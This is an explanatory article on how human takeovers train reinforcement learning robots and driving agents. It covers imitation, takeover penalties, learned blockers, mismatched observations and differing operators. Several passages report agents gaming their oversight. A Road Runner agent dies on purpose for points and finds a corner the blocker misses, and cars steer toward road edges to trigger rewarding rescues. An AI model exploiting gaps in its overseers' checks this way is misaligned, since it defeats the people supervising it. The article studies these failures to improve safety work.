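# Why human interventions may fail to make a reinforcement learning agent safer: differences between operators and mismatched observations

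## What a human intervention tells a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. When the program controls a robot, trial and error can hurt people or break objects, so engineers often station an operator next to the robot who can block an action or take the controls. The operator prevents the immediate accident, and the takeover also goes into a log that the robot later trains on. Whether the robot becomes safer without the operator depends on what the log contains and how the training method uses it.

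Suppose a robot arm is carrying a glass jar across a kitchen table. The jar comes within a few centimetres of the edge, and the arm keeps moving outward. The operator grabs a joystick, steers the arm back to the middle of the table and lets go.

The state is everything in this situation that affects what happens next: the position of the arm, the weight of the jar, the grip of the rubber fingers. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the robot through its sensors, perhaps a camera image and a set of joint angles. An action is one motor command, and the robot issues many of them per second. The policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the rule that turns an observation into an action. It is usually a neural network, and training changes its adjustable numbers $\theta$. The reward $r_t$ is the score at time step $t$, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected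 value of

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The value $Q(s,a)$ is the total the robot can expect after it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Nobody has a good formula for "carry the jar carefully", which is one reason to learn from the operator in the first place.

### What the log contains

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), a method for learning from takeovers, records the state, the robot's action, the operator's action and the next state at each time step. It leaves the operator's action undefined when nobody intervenes. This kind of log contains three signals: when the operator took over, what corrective action they took, and the preceding steps where they did not intervene.

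The moment of takeover indicates trouble but does not identify the action that caused it. A robot arm's mistake may have been a wide swing two seconds earlier. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes an earlier method, Expert Intervention Learning, that therefore counts the states from shortly before the takeover as "bad states". An operator who oversees a slowed-down video game can inspect each proposed action before the game executes it. But as Korkmaz and Bıyık point out, an operator who watches a moving arm has to decide before seeing the next command, and must therefore predict what the arm will do. Someone who saw the arm drop a jar yesterday will probably grab the joystick sooner today, even if the arm has improved overnight.

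The corrective action is more specific. It gives a way out of this position, in the robot's own motor commands.

Silence fills most of the log, and many methods treat it as approval. Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that an operator who chooses not to intervene has judged the robot's actions good enough. Their own model shows how weak that approval can be. In it, an operator whose preferred action is $a_H$ intervenes with probability

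$$\Phi\big(Q(s,a_H) - \mathbb{E}[Q(s,a')] - c\big),$$

where $a'$ is the action that the operator expects from the robot, $c$ is the effort of intervening, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Silence therefore means that a takeover did not seem worth the effort. Korkmaz and Bıyık illustrate the point with a jar at the edge of a countertop: people are likely to step in when it is glass and less likely when it is plastic. A robot that takes silence over a plastic jar as proof that the edge is safe has drawn the wrong lesson.

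### Copying the correction

The imitation route trains the policy to reproduce the corrective actions. If $D$ is the set of logged pairs of an observation $o$ and a corrective action $a_H$, training minimises

$$\sum_{(o,\,a_H)\in D} \lVert \pi_\theta(o) - a_H \rVert^2 .$$

This is ordinary supervised learning, the technique used to train image classifiers on labelled photographs. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018), in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, used it to teach a simulated drone to land on a small platform. The operator held down a joystick trigger to override the drone, and the program added the operator's commands to the training set and updated the policy during the session.

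The source of the examples matters a great deal. A careful person who demonstrates the whole task never brings the jar near the edge, and so never shows how to get it back. The trained policy makes a small error, reaches a position that no example covers, and then makes a larger error. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on the resulting loss. Suppose the task lasts $T$ steps, with a loss between 0 and 1 at each step, and the policy departs from the expert's choice with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits. The policy's total loss can then exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, that is 100, the total loss from failing at every step.

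The bound shrinks if the 1% error rate holds in the states that the learner reaches. The excess is then at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task. If the expert could undo a mistake at once, $u$ is about 1 and the bound falls from 100 to 1. If the mistake sends a jar over the edge, $u$ can be nearly as large as the number of steps left, and the improvement disappears. Better training data do not protect a robot from irreversible mistakes, so someone also has to be able to take the controls.

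Ross and colleagues built on this result with an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. DAgger trains a first policy on expert demonstrations and runs it. The expert then supplies the right action for every state the policy visited, and DAgger adds these answers to the data and trains a new policy on all of it. As the cycle repeats, the data come to cover the situations that the learner's own errors produce.

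People find this kind of labelling hard. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, calculate that a 30-second task with 20 commands per second would need 600 labels per attempt, each an estimate of a precise arm movement. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, note that people rely on feedback to steer. They get none if their commands never reach the machine, and if they share control with it from step to step, they experience something like a lag in the steering.

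HG-DAgger, where HG stands for "human-gated", leaves the decision to the operator. The robot acts until the operator judges that it has entered an unsafe region. The operator then takes over, has sole control until the robot is safe again, and hands control back. In symbols, the action that the machine executes is

$$a_t = g(x_t)\,\pi_H(x_t) + \big(1-g(x_t)\big)\,\pi_\theta(o_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the full state, $\pi_H$ is the operator's way of acting, and the gate $g$ equals 1 during an intervention and 0 otherwise. New training examples come only from the recoveries. When Kelly and colleagues trained a simulated car to weave between stationary ones, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, measured by collisions and by departures from the road.

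In DAgger the expert labels every state on the learner's path, whereas in HG-DAgger the operator's sense of danger determines which states enter the data. Two operators who would steer identically once in control therefore produce different training sets if one takes over sooner. According to Mandlekar and colleagues, discarding the steps where the operator stays silent can also change the robot's behaviour sharply from one round of training to the next and cause new mistakes. They instead train on equal-sized batches of takeover steps and silent steps, so that the robot also copies its own uninterrupted actions.

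### Penalising the takeover

The penalty route ignores the question of whether the operator's correction was any good. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, give the robot a reward of

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the operator takes over at step } t+1,\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and apply reinforcement learning to the result. Discounting spreads the blame backwards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty that arrives 20 steps after an action still counts for $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82 of its full size, so the wide swing that sent the jar towards the edge loses value along with the last centimetre of travel.

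Luo and colleagues motivate the method with the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning to avoid such situations. Recognising a mistake is often easier than correcting it well, and treating the intervention as a penalty only requires the operator to recognise the mistake. However, operators must be more likely to step in when the robot's action is bad.

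The absence of an intervention matters a lot because it gives the agent the highest possible reward, which is zero. A dangerous movement that no operator interrupts receives the same reward as a safe one. An arm that never moved would also receive the maximum reward, unless the operator took over out of impatience.

### Replacing the operator with a classifier

A third approach leaves the policy alone and imitates the operator's veto. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, had a person watch an agent play Atari games and block actions that would lead to a catastrophe. Each pair of a state $s$ and a proposed action $a$ received a label $y$, equal to 1 if the person blocked it and 0 if not. They then trained a classifier $f_\phi$, the blocker, to predict the label by minimising the cross-entropy

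$$-\sum \big[\,y \log f_\phi(s,a) + (1-y)\log\big(1-f_\phi(s,a)\big)\big].$$

The blocker gives each action a score between 0 and 1. After the person leaves, it replaces every action that scores above a threshold $\tau$ with a safe one, which in the game Pong was always "up". Lowering the threshold prevents more catastrophes but also blocks more harmless actions. Saunders and colleagues preferred to block too much, and suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the task. The agent's own policy may stay as reckless as it was, so the agent is unprotected in situations that the blocker's training didn't cover.

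Engineers also combine these routes. HIL-SERL, a reinforcement learning system for robot arms, stores the operator's corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary experience. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extends it with automatic controllers that perform most of the rescues. Across five manipulation tasks, the average rate of human intervention was 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL, but the method kept human takeover as the safety override.

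### The assumption behind all three routes

In their simplest form, the imitation route, the penalty route and the blocker all treat the intervention as a fixed function of what the robot observes, perhaps with some random noise. Write $I$ for the event that the operator intervenes and $o_R$ for the robot's observation. The assumption is that a single probability,

$$P(I \mid o_R),$$

describes the operator's behaviour, and that a similar expression describes the choice of corrective action. (The robot's own action belongs behind the bar as well, but the learner always knows it, so the short form omits it.) The simulated operator that Luo and colleagues use in many of their experiments is a typical case. It steps in with a high probability, such as 0.95, when the robot's action is worse than its own by more than a set margin, and with a low probability otherwise. Noise of this sort does limited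 damage. An operator whose thumb slips now and then adds errors in both directions, and with enough data the learner can still recover the underlying rule.

Real operators act on what they see themselves, and they differ from one another. A more accurate expression is

$$P(I \mid o_H, k),$$

where $o_H$ is the operator's observation and $k$ is the operator's identity. Most papers write one letter, $s$, for the robot's view and the operator's view alike, which makes the difference easy to overlook. HG-DAgger is an exception: in the formula above, the operator acts on the full state $x_t$ and the robot only on the observation $o_t$.

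The difference between $o_H$ and $o_R$ is the observation mismatch, and it is common in practice. In the drone experiment of Goecks and colleagues, the operator watched video at about 35 frames per second while the policy received 15 numbers about 10 times per second. In two of the Atari games, the agent received grey images of 42 by 42 pixels, and even the blocker received larger images, in colour. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) note in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that a human expert often has much richer senses than the robot, but the robot may record some quantities more accurately and more often than a person can.

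Memory can also create a mismatch between operator and learner. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) logged eight people supervising a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks. The quality of the robot's current action, compared with the best available one, was nearly the same at steps with and without a takeover. Takeovers tended to follow a stretch in which the robot's progress had stalled or reversed. A simulator study of eight people is weak evidence for a general law, but the result counts against any method that explains a takeover from a single instant. Engineers can easily reduce this mismatch by giving the learner recent history. Korkmaz and Bıyık did so in their simulated arm tasks, giving the policy the three previous states along with the current one.

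The letter $k$ stands for operator differences. Osa and colleagues observe that many imitation methods implicitly assume a single expert. A robot that trains for weeks, however, is likely to have several. Operators can differ in when they intervene and in how they do it, which Teegavarapu and colleagues model separately as a gate and a human policy.

A learner that has only $o_R$ and a pooled log ends up with an average:

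$$P(I \mid o_R) = \sum_{k}\sum_{o_H} P(o_H, k \mid o_R)\; P(I \mid o_H, k).$$

Suppose two operators share the supervision of the arm equally. The cautious one always takes over when the jar is 10 centimetres from the edge, and the bold one waits until it is 2 centimetres away. If the jar passes the 5-centimetre mark under the arm's own control, the bold operator must be on duty, because the cautious one would already have taken over. But if the arm starts with the jar at that mark, the cautious operator intervenes at once and the bold one does not, so the logged intervention rate is 0.5. Now suppose there is only one operator. Half the jars are glass and half are clear plastic, and the robot's camera cannot tell them apart. The operator takes over at 5 centimetres for glass and lets plastic pass, so the logged rate for the same observation is again 0.5. The jar's material is a hidden variable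 because it affects what the operator does but is missing from what the robot observes.

A blocker that fits either log perfectly will output 0.5 at that distance. If the log comes from two operators, a threshold of 0.4 reproduces the cautious one and a threshold of 0.6 reproduces the bold one, and both may be acceptable. If the log instead covers two kinds of jar, no threshold reproduces what the operator did, because 0.4 stops every jar and 0.6 lets the glass ones through.

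## Safe under supervision and safe without it

With its threshold at 0.4, the blocker in the kitchen example stops every jar at the 5-centimetre mark, so no glass breaks even if the arm's own policy is still careless. When researchers report that interventions made an agent safer, they may therefore mean that fewer accidents happened while an operator was watching, while a trained blocker was running, or when the policy acted alone, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

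Safety under an operator's eyes is the easiest to achieve. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, derive a limit on the number of bad actions during training. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the operator does something bad while in control, $\kappa$ the probability that the agent chooses a bad action and the operator lets it through, and $\psi$ the share of steps that the operator controls. The expected number of bad actions, with later ones discounted by $\gamma$, is then at most

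$$\frac{\kappa + \epsilon\,\psi}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\kappa = 0.001$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\psi = 0.3$, the limit is 0.4. If the agent is so bad that the operator has to control every step, the limit rises only to 1.1. The formula includes the operator's mistakes and lapses of attention but not the probability that the policy would cause an accident by itself, so a low accident count during training largely reflects the operator's reliability.

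### Four hours of oversight and a trained blocker

Saunders and colleagues ran the classic test of a blocker on Atari games, using a scheme they called human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL). An Atari character's death does no real harm, so they first had to define what would count as a catastrophe. They chose letting the paddle come close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on Level 1 in Road Runner. An operator can prevent all of these at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up. They left out errors such as losing a point in Pong, where the decisive mistake may lie hundreds of frames back.

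A person first watched a new agent for about four and a half hours (four in Pong), and the agent received a penalty for each blocked action. The researchers then paused the game to train the blocker. The blocker then replaced the person, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

In Pong and Space Invaders, agents with oversight caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well, while agents without it caused more than ten thousand in each game. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents that had played no part in its training. One of these agents had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, so it was safe only with the blocker.

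Saunders and colleagues also measured how often the ordinary Pong agent would have caused a catastrophe without protection. After mastering the game, it still attempted one about once in 83 episodes, although each attempt brought a penalty. In a separate comparison, a person blocked the agent's catastrophes at first, then stopped blocking them while the agent received large penalties for them. Its catastrophe rate dropped to a low level but did not appear to approach zero in any of the three games.

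The researchers attribute the Pong agent's continued attempts to enter the forbidden zone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old lesson while it learns from new data. An agent that avoids the zone stops producing examples of it to learn from. The policy's probability of making a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped entirely only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its most probable action.

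In Road Runner, the blocker itself had a weakness. If the character dies at the right moment, it repeats part of Level 1, where points come more easily than on Level 2, so an agent can score more by dying. An early version of the blocker kept deaths rare for about 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top of the screen into the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. The blocker did not stop this, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

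Saunders and colleagues presume that the corner looked too different from the training images, but the repair they describe used the same images. They searched the 20,000 frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the classifier. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which suggests that wrong labels caused at least part of the failure. A few random errors would hardly affect an average over all frames, but the agent earned points wherever the blocker was wrong, so it kept going back to those places.

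Saunders and Sastry, two of the paper's authors, were the operators and had helped to define the catastrophes. The experiment therefore does not show how a blocker performs when operators disagree about what is dangerous. The blocker also received colour images while the agent received grey ones, so even if the blocker can recognise a danger, the policy may not be able to.

The method also becomes more expensive as agents improve. Saunders and colleagues estimate the operator's working time as

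$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per frame, $\rho$ is the number of frames per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempts that the blocker needs as examples. For Pong this is 0.8 seconds times 166 times 120, a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the oversight had begun with an agent like that, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

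### A drone that depended on its rescuer

In *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) tested the same policies with and without supervision. A simulated drone had to cross an area ten metres square, around walls and buckets. An automatic expert took over when it predicted that a person would. The drone received a reward of at most 7 per step and a penalty of 5 for each step under the expert's control.

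One version of the agent learned from this penalty alone. Wang and colleagues left the steps during a takeover out of the policy's update because the expert chose those actions. The agent earned acceptable rewards and needed an acceptable amount of help while the expert supervised it, but it collided in 42% of the tests without the expert. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which had learned by crashing, collided in 22.5%, and an agent trained with DAgger collided in 24%.

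The penalty had taught the drone to stay out of situations in which the expert would step in. It had taught the drone nothing about getting out of them, because the expert always did that part. Wang and colleagues therefore built a second version that also copies the expert during takeovers. It minimises

$$-\sum_{g_t=0}\Psi_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t) \;+\; \alpha\sum_{g_t=1}\lVert \mu_\theta(o_t)-a_{H,t}\rVert^2 ,$$

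where $g_t$ is 1 during a takeover, $\Psi_t$ measures how much better than expected things went after the action, $\mu_\theta(o_t)$ is the policy's average action and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the copying. This agent had no collisions without supervision, averaged over the last five evaluations on ten test courses. It had never experienced a collision in training either. The expert prevented about 95% of them, and the researchers discarded the episodes with the rest.

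Wang and colleagues then trained a real drone while a person held the remote control. The share of time under human control fell substantially, but it did not fall below 1% as it had in simulation. They never tested this drone without its operator because they considered that unsafe, so the real flights are evidence only of safety under supervision.

### When a rescue rewards the mistake

Supervision can also teach an agent to prefer a dangerous action. Suppose the kitchen arm receives a reward of 1 when the jar arrives. A short path along the edge of the table takes 20 steps, and a longer one through the middle takes 40. On the short path the jar would fall half the time, but the operator always saves it without adding any steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the short path is worth $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82, and the long one about 0.67, so the arm learns to travel along the edge. Without the operator,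 the short path is worth only about 0.41.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, point out this problem in a method that learns from recorded outcomes. If the operator rescues an attempt and it succeeds, the success also raises the estimated value of the errors that led to the rescue. A penalty for takeovers can restore the right order. If the penalty is 1 point and the rescue happens ten steps into the short path, that path is worth about 0.37.

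*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) reports a similar failure in a driving simulator. Its method, HACO, uses no reward from the simulator. It raises the estimated value of the human driver's actions, lowers the value of the actions that the driver overrode, and separately penalises takeovers. When Li and colleagues removed the penalty, the car learned to head straight for the edge of the road, because the takeover that followed led to actions with high estimated value. In tests without a human driver, the car never reached its destination.

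The form of the penalty mattered too. HACO charges the agent only at the first step of a takeover, and the charge is

$$C = 1 - \frac{a_R \cdot a_H}{\lVert a_R\rVert\,\lVert a_H\rVert},$$

where $a_R$ is the car's action and $a_H$ the driver's. It is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 2 if they are opposite. People react late, so the car may already be correcting its error when the driver takes over, and this formula then charges it little. When Li and colleagues used a constant charge of 1 instead, the car stayed at its starting point. It had 0.42 crashes per test episode, fewer than the 0.79 of the complete method, and it never arrived anywhere. Crash counts are therefore hard to interpret without a success rate.

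### Policies that worked alone

HACO and several later methods produced agents that could work without an operator. The table compares two of these methods with SAC and TD3, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. In the tests, all four agents drove alone on 50 simulated roads not used in training.

| Method | Training steps | Crashes during training | Crashes per test episode | Test success |
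|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 1,000,000 | about 2,760 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| TD3 | 1,000,000 | about 1,740 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| HACO | 30,000 | about 30 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| PVP | 40,000 | about 77 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

HACO had about 1/90 as many crashes as SAC during training, but once the driver had left, the two agents were about equally safe and successful. Reaching that level in 50 minutes, with 3% of SAC's practice and no reward from the simulator, is a considerable achievement. But HACO's unsupervised car still crashed about five times as often as a person in the recorded demonstrations. HACO did better in CARLA, another driving simulator, where its unsupervised car had 11.84 safety violations against 80.84 for the standard algorithm PPO, with the same success rate of 0.35.

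One person supervised each HACO experiment, and Li and colleagues ran the main one three times. The person watched the simulated road on a screen, while the car received numbers giving its speed, its heading, the route, and 240 distances to nearby vehicles. The operator's habits still affected how the agents drove. People usually rescue a car by slowing it down, and Li and colleagues think this is why their agents drove slowly and often gave way at junctions.

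Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), by Peng and colleagues, sets a target value for each step of a takeover: +1 for the driver's action and −1 for the action the agent had chosen. Ordinary value learning, without the reward, then spreads these values to the steps where the driver did not intervene. The method assumes that people always demonstrate the right action. Its agent finished more routes than the others in the table, but also had the most crashes per episode.

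Five students with driving licences took part in the PVP study, and a real person supervised every run. The students watched a screen, while the car received a list of numbers or, in CARLA, a bird's-eye image. Peng and colleagues told them all to intervene when they saw danger, a traffic violation or anything they would not have done themselves. The main results are averages, so they do not show whether some of the five trained safer cars than others. The results also look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers tested several saved versions of each agent and reported the best.

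In the same study, Peng and colleagues ran HACO with a keyboard and measured a success rate of 0.139, compared with the 0.83 that Li and colleagues had measured with a steering wheel. The people, the controls and the number of repetitions all differed, so these figures don't show how much of the gap came from the operators.

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) tested the approach on real robots in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*. Their method, PVP4Real, adds direct copying of the operator's actions to PVP, much as Wang and colleagues added it to their penalty. A person with a joystick trained a wheeled delivery robot in a corridor for 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision. The robot then drove alone and succeeded in every trial in an empty corridor, 85% of trials with fixed obstacles, 90% with a person walking around it, and every emergency-stop trial.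 A robot trained only to copy a similar amount of demonstration data succeeded in between 25% and 60% of trials.

These trials test the policy alone, on real hardware and with people in the way, so they are better evidence of independent safety than a low crash count in training. However, there were only 20 trials of each kind, and a robot with a true failure rate of 14% would pass all 20 about one time in twenty. Peng and colleagues also do not state how many people operated the robots or what those people could see. The operator's view matters in the emergency stop test, where a person outside the camera's view suddenly appeared in front of the robot, and the robot passed if it stopped as soon as it saw the person. An operator standing in the corridor might have noticed the person earlier, but the test did not require the robot to anticipate anything.

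The best-known results for robot arms come from HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. A person corrects the arm with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller for movement in three dimensions, and the arm receives a reward when a trained classifier classifies the task as complete. After one to two and a half hours of training, the arms succeeded almost every time on nearly all tasks, including assembling parts of a computer motherboard and flipping an object in a pan. On average, their success rate was about double that of imitation learning with the same amount of human data, and they worked 1.8 times as fast.

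These figures measure whether the arm finished the task. They are weaker evidence about accidents, because a separate low-level controller was there to keep contact with objects safe during training, whatever the policy tried. HIL-SERL also pools all corrections without recording who made them or what that person could see. ReF-HIL reran HIL-SERL as a comparison on five tasks of its own and reports higher success rates for its own method, between 91.7% and 100% without help. It plots success without help separately from the intervention rate, so readers can see whether an arm has become competent or only succeeds because its operator intervenes often.

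### What a single simulated expert leaves untested

Human supervisors are expensive, so researchers often replace them with a program. For the simulated part of the PVP4Real study, Peng, Liu and Zhou trained a driving agent for 20 million steps, until it reached about 80% of its destinations and crashed in about 10% of episodes. This agent supervised the learner and took over whenever the learner chose an action to which the agent's own policy assigned a probability below 0.05. With this agent as the supervisor, the researchers could repeat every experiment eight times.

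The expert's rule uses the same state as the learner's policy, and there is only one expert. In symbols, $o_H = o_R$ and $k$ never changes, so

$$P(I \mid o_H, k) = P(I \mid o_R),$$

and the assumption behind the imitation route, the penalty route and the blocker holds by construction. The eight repetitions vary the random numbers in the training and never the operator. A good result shows that the method works when the assumption is true. A method that breaks down when operators step in at different moments, or when the operator alone can see that a jar is made of glass, could score just as well.

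A simulated expert does not get tired or react late either. Participants in the PVP study reported that agents with random variation in their actions swerved often and were hard to correct in time. Peng and colleagues removed the randomness from PVP for this reason. In CARLA, PVP's success rate was 0.73 without the randomness and 0.20 with it. Part of that difference may come from the learning algorithm, but a simulated expert that responds within a single step would not have revealed that people struggle to correct such agents in time.

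The expert in the drone experiment was also a single program, but it learned its timing from 50,000 frames of people supervising a simulated drone. It had the exact positions of the obstacles, which the drone had to infer from coarse depth images and a few other sensors. The agent that copied it still flew without collisions. Memory probably helped. In a preliminary test, a network given the last 2.5 seconds of observations copied the expert with an average squared error of 0.0044, compared with more than 0.02 for a network given only the current observation. Wang and colleagues did not test a second expert restricted to the drone's own sensors, so their experiment cannot show whether the hidden positions made learning harder.

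## Operators who step in at different moments

Even if an operator sees exactly what the robot's sensors record, the moment of takeover can mislead a learning method. The same person may react early on one occasion and late on the next, and two people may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A simple model keeps these causes apart. Let $z_t$ be the risk that the operator perceives at time $t$, $b_k$ the level of risk at which operator $k$ decides to act, and $d$ the delay between that decision and the moment the operator has control. The takeover then happens at

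$$t_{\text{takeover}} = \min\{t : z_t > b_k\} + d .$$

A single operator's risk threshold and reaction delay both vary, because people get tired or look away. Operators also differ from one another in lasting ways, with one person usually accepting less risk or reacting more slowly than another.

Suppose the kitchen arm moves the jar towards the edge of the table at 10 centimetres per second. A worried but slow operator decides to act when the jar is 10 centimetres from the edge and needs 0.8 seconds to take control. A relaxed but quick operator decides at 4 centimetres and needs 0.2 seconds. Both take control when the jar is 2 centimetres from the edge, so their logs look the same. At 15 centimetres per second, the relaxed operator catches the jar with 1 centimetre to spare, but the worried one is too late. A log from a single speed therefore isn't enough to tell whether an operator tolerates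 risk or reacts slowly.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, represent the threshold and the delay with one number. In their model, the operator adds up the robot's errors over a recent window and takes over when the total passes a threshold, which is higher for a distracted operator. In the data they collected from people, operators were late for several reasons. Some did not react in time, and some saw a slow mistake developing but waited to see whether the agent would recover. Unlike a slow reaction, waiting is a choice about risk, but both delay the takeover.

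### How much one person varies

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, measured how consistently people time their interventions. They collected 100 videos of π0, a robot control model, failing at 52 manipulation tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would intervene. For both operators, over half of the interventions differed in timing by more than 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second. For the less consistent operator, 39% of interventions differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100. An arm moving at 10 centimetres per second travels about 3 centimetres in 10 frames and 33 centimetres in 100.

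The footage was identical each time, so the robot's behaviour cannot explain these differences, which are variation within one operator. The measurement is much weaker evidence of how operators differ from each other, because two people are too few and because Zhang and colleagues report how widely each person's marks spread, not whether one person usually marked earlier. Watching recorded video also differs from live supervision, since the viewers could not prevent anything and may have remembered by the fifth viewing how each video ended.

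The timing of interventions also affects how fast a robot learns. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) describes a large effect on two methods in particular, HIL-SERL and ConRFT, which fine-tunes a pretrained robot policy using human corrections. The researchers therefore wrote a procedure in which operators let the robot explore after a severe deviation, step in early if such deviations keep happening, and demonstrate the whole task after five failed episodes in a row. They concede that people cannot follow it strictly. One person supervised all the online training, which makes the comparison between methods fairer but leaves open how the methods would perform with a different operator.

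### What late takeovers teach

A robot that copies late takeovers may learn only last-moment rescues, like the car that learns to brake hard just before a collision. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of late takeovers on a simulated humanoid, using a program as the expert so that they could control the delay. They trained HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size, and its average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium delays and 3,343 with long delays. Episodes ended early about three times as often with long delays as with short ones. Late takeovers show the robot how to escape from serious trouble, but in this experiment that did not make up for the missing examples of how to avoid it.

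A late takeover does more damage when a method treats the absence of a takeover as approval, because the steps between the mistake and the takeover then count as good behaviour. Zhu and colleagues compared several methods on a simulated four-lane highway with human operators. Expert Intervention Learning, which penalises states shortly before a takeover and rewards states without one, produced the fastest car, but it crashed or left the road in every test. This happened even though the researchers had tried to help the method by not counting the 30 steps before each takeover as good. HG-DAgger, which ignores steps without a takeover, failed in 85% of tests.

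Their own method failed in 34%. It asks the operator to grade each takeover afterwards, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that the operator could not prevent. The grade serves as an estimate of the operator's threshold at that moment. The method then learns a cost for each action by comparing stretches of driving. If one stretch led to a takeover at threshold $\alpha_i$ and another passed in silence at threshold $\alpha_j$, it ranks the interrupted stretch as worse only if

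$$\alpha_i \ge \alpha_j .$$

If operator $i$'s threshold $\alpha_i$ is at least as high as operator $j$'s threshold $\alpha_j$, the stretch that $i$ interrupted can be ranked as worse than the one that $j$ did not, because the first must have accumulated more error than $\alpha_i$ and the second no more than $\alpha_j$. If $\alpha_i$ is lower, the method leaves the two stretches unranked, because a strict operator may have interrupted something that a distracted one would have let pass.

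The quality of the grades matters. When the researchers replaced the operators' own grades with the threshold they had asked the operators to aim for, the failure rate rose to 58%. The method's advantage was also smaller in a simulated roundabout, where it failed in 24% of tests, against 36% for HG-DAgger. The same comparison could in principle rank takeovers by different people, since the grades refer to how close the car came to crashing. However, Zhu and colleagues do not report results by operator, and the method would go wrong if two people graded the same near miss differently.

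When the agent is penalized for a takeover, a later takeover counts less against the mistake that caused it, because the penalty is discounted. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a delay of 100 steps leaves 37% of the penalty. If delays are equally long on average after every kind of mistake, the penalty shrinks by about the same share for each, and the worst action still has the lowest value.

This can fail in two ways. If the operator is so slow that the episode ends first, the robot receives no penalty for its mistake. And once the operator has decided to take over, the robot receives the penalty whatever it does in the meantime. An arm that turns back during those 0.8 seconds scores no better than one that continues outward, so the robot cannot learn from the penalty to turn back.

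### When the work rota sets the policy

Lasting differences between people cause a different problem. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for placing a cup near the edge of a shelf. A strict operator always takes over when it tries, which costs the robot 1 point and ends the episode. A lenient operator never does. If the strict operator covers a share $p$ of the shifts, an attempt is worth

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-1) = 1 - 2p .$$

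If the robot can earn nothing any other way, it will learn to place cups near the edge when $p$ is below 0.5 and to avoid the edge when $p$ is higher. If it can earn 0.4 points by placing the cup in the middle of the shelf, the threshold drops to $p = 0.3$. The person who draws up the work rota therefore determines what the robot learns, probably without knowing it. The formula does not include the actual risk of a cup falling.

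Whether this leads to caution or danger depends on which operator is right. If cups near the edge are safe, a strict majority only makes the robot less useful. Now suppose that one cup in 1,000 falls and does damage worth 2,000 points, so that an attempt is really worth about −1. With $p = 0.2$, the value estimated from the log is +0.6 unless a cup falls during training. If the robot makes 100 attempts under the lenient operator, there is a 90% chance that no cup falls. Frequent accidents would correct the lenient operator's judgement if the reward included them, but rare and serious ones probably won't happen until the operators have gone.

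The order of the shifts also matters. If the strict operator supervises the first week, the robot may stop trying, leaving the lenient operator with nothing to approve. If the lenient operator goes first, the robot keeps trying and the strict operator's takeovers accumulate later. The effects of early strictness can therefore last longer than those of early leniency, unless the training method keeps making the robot try actions whose estimated value is currently low.

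Without the point for success, an attempt is worth $-p$, while any action that nobody interrupts is worth 0, so the robot does best to avoid the edge even if the strict operator works only one shift in twenty. A robot that learns only from takeover penalties follows the strictest operator on the team, as long as it has enough data and some action that everyone accepts.

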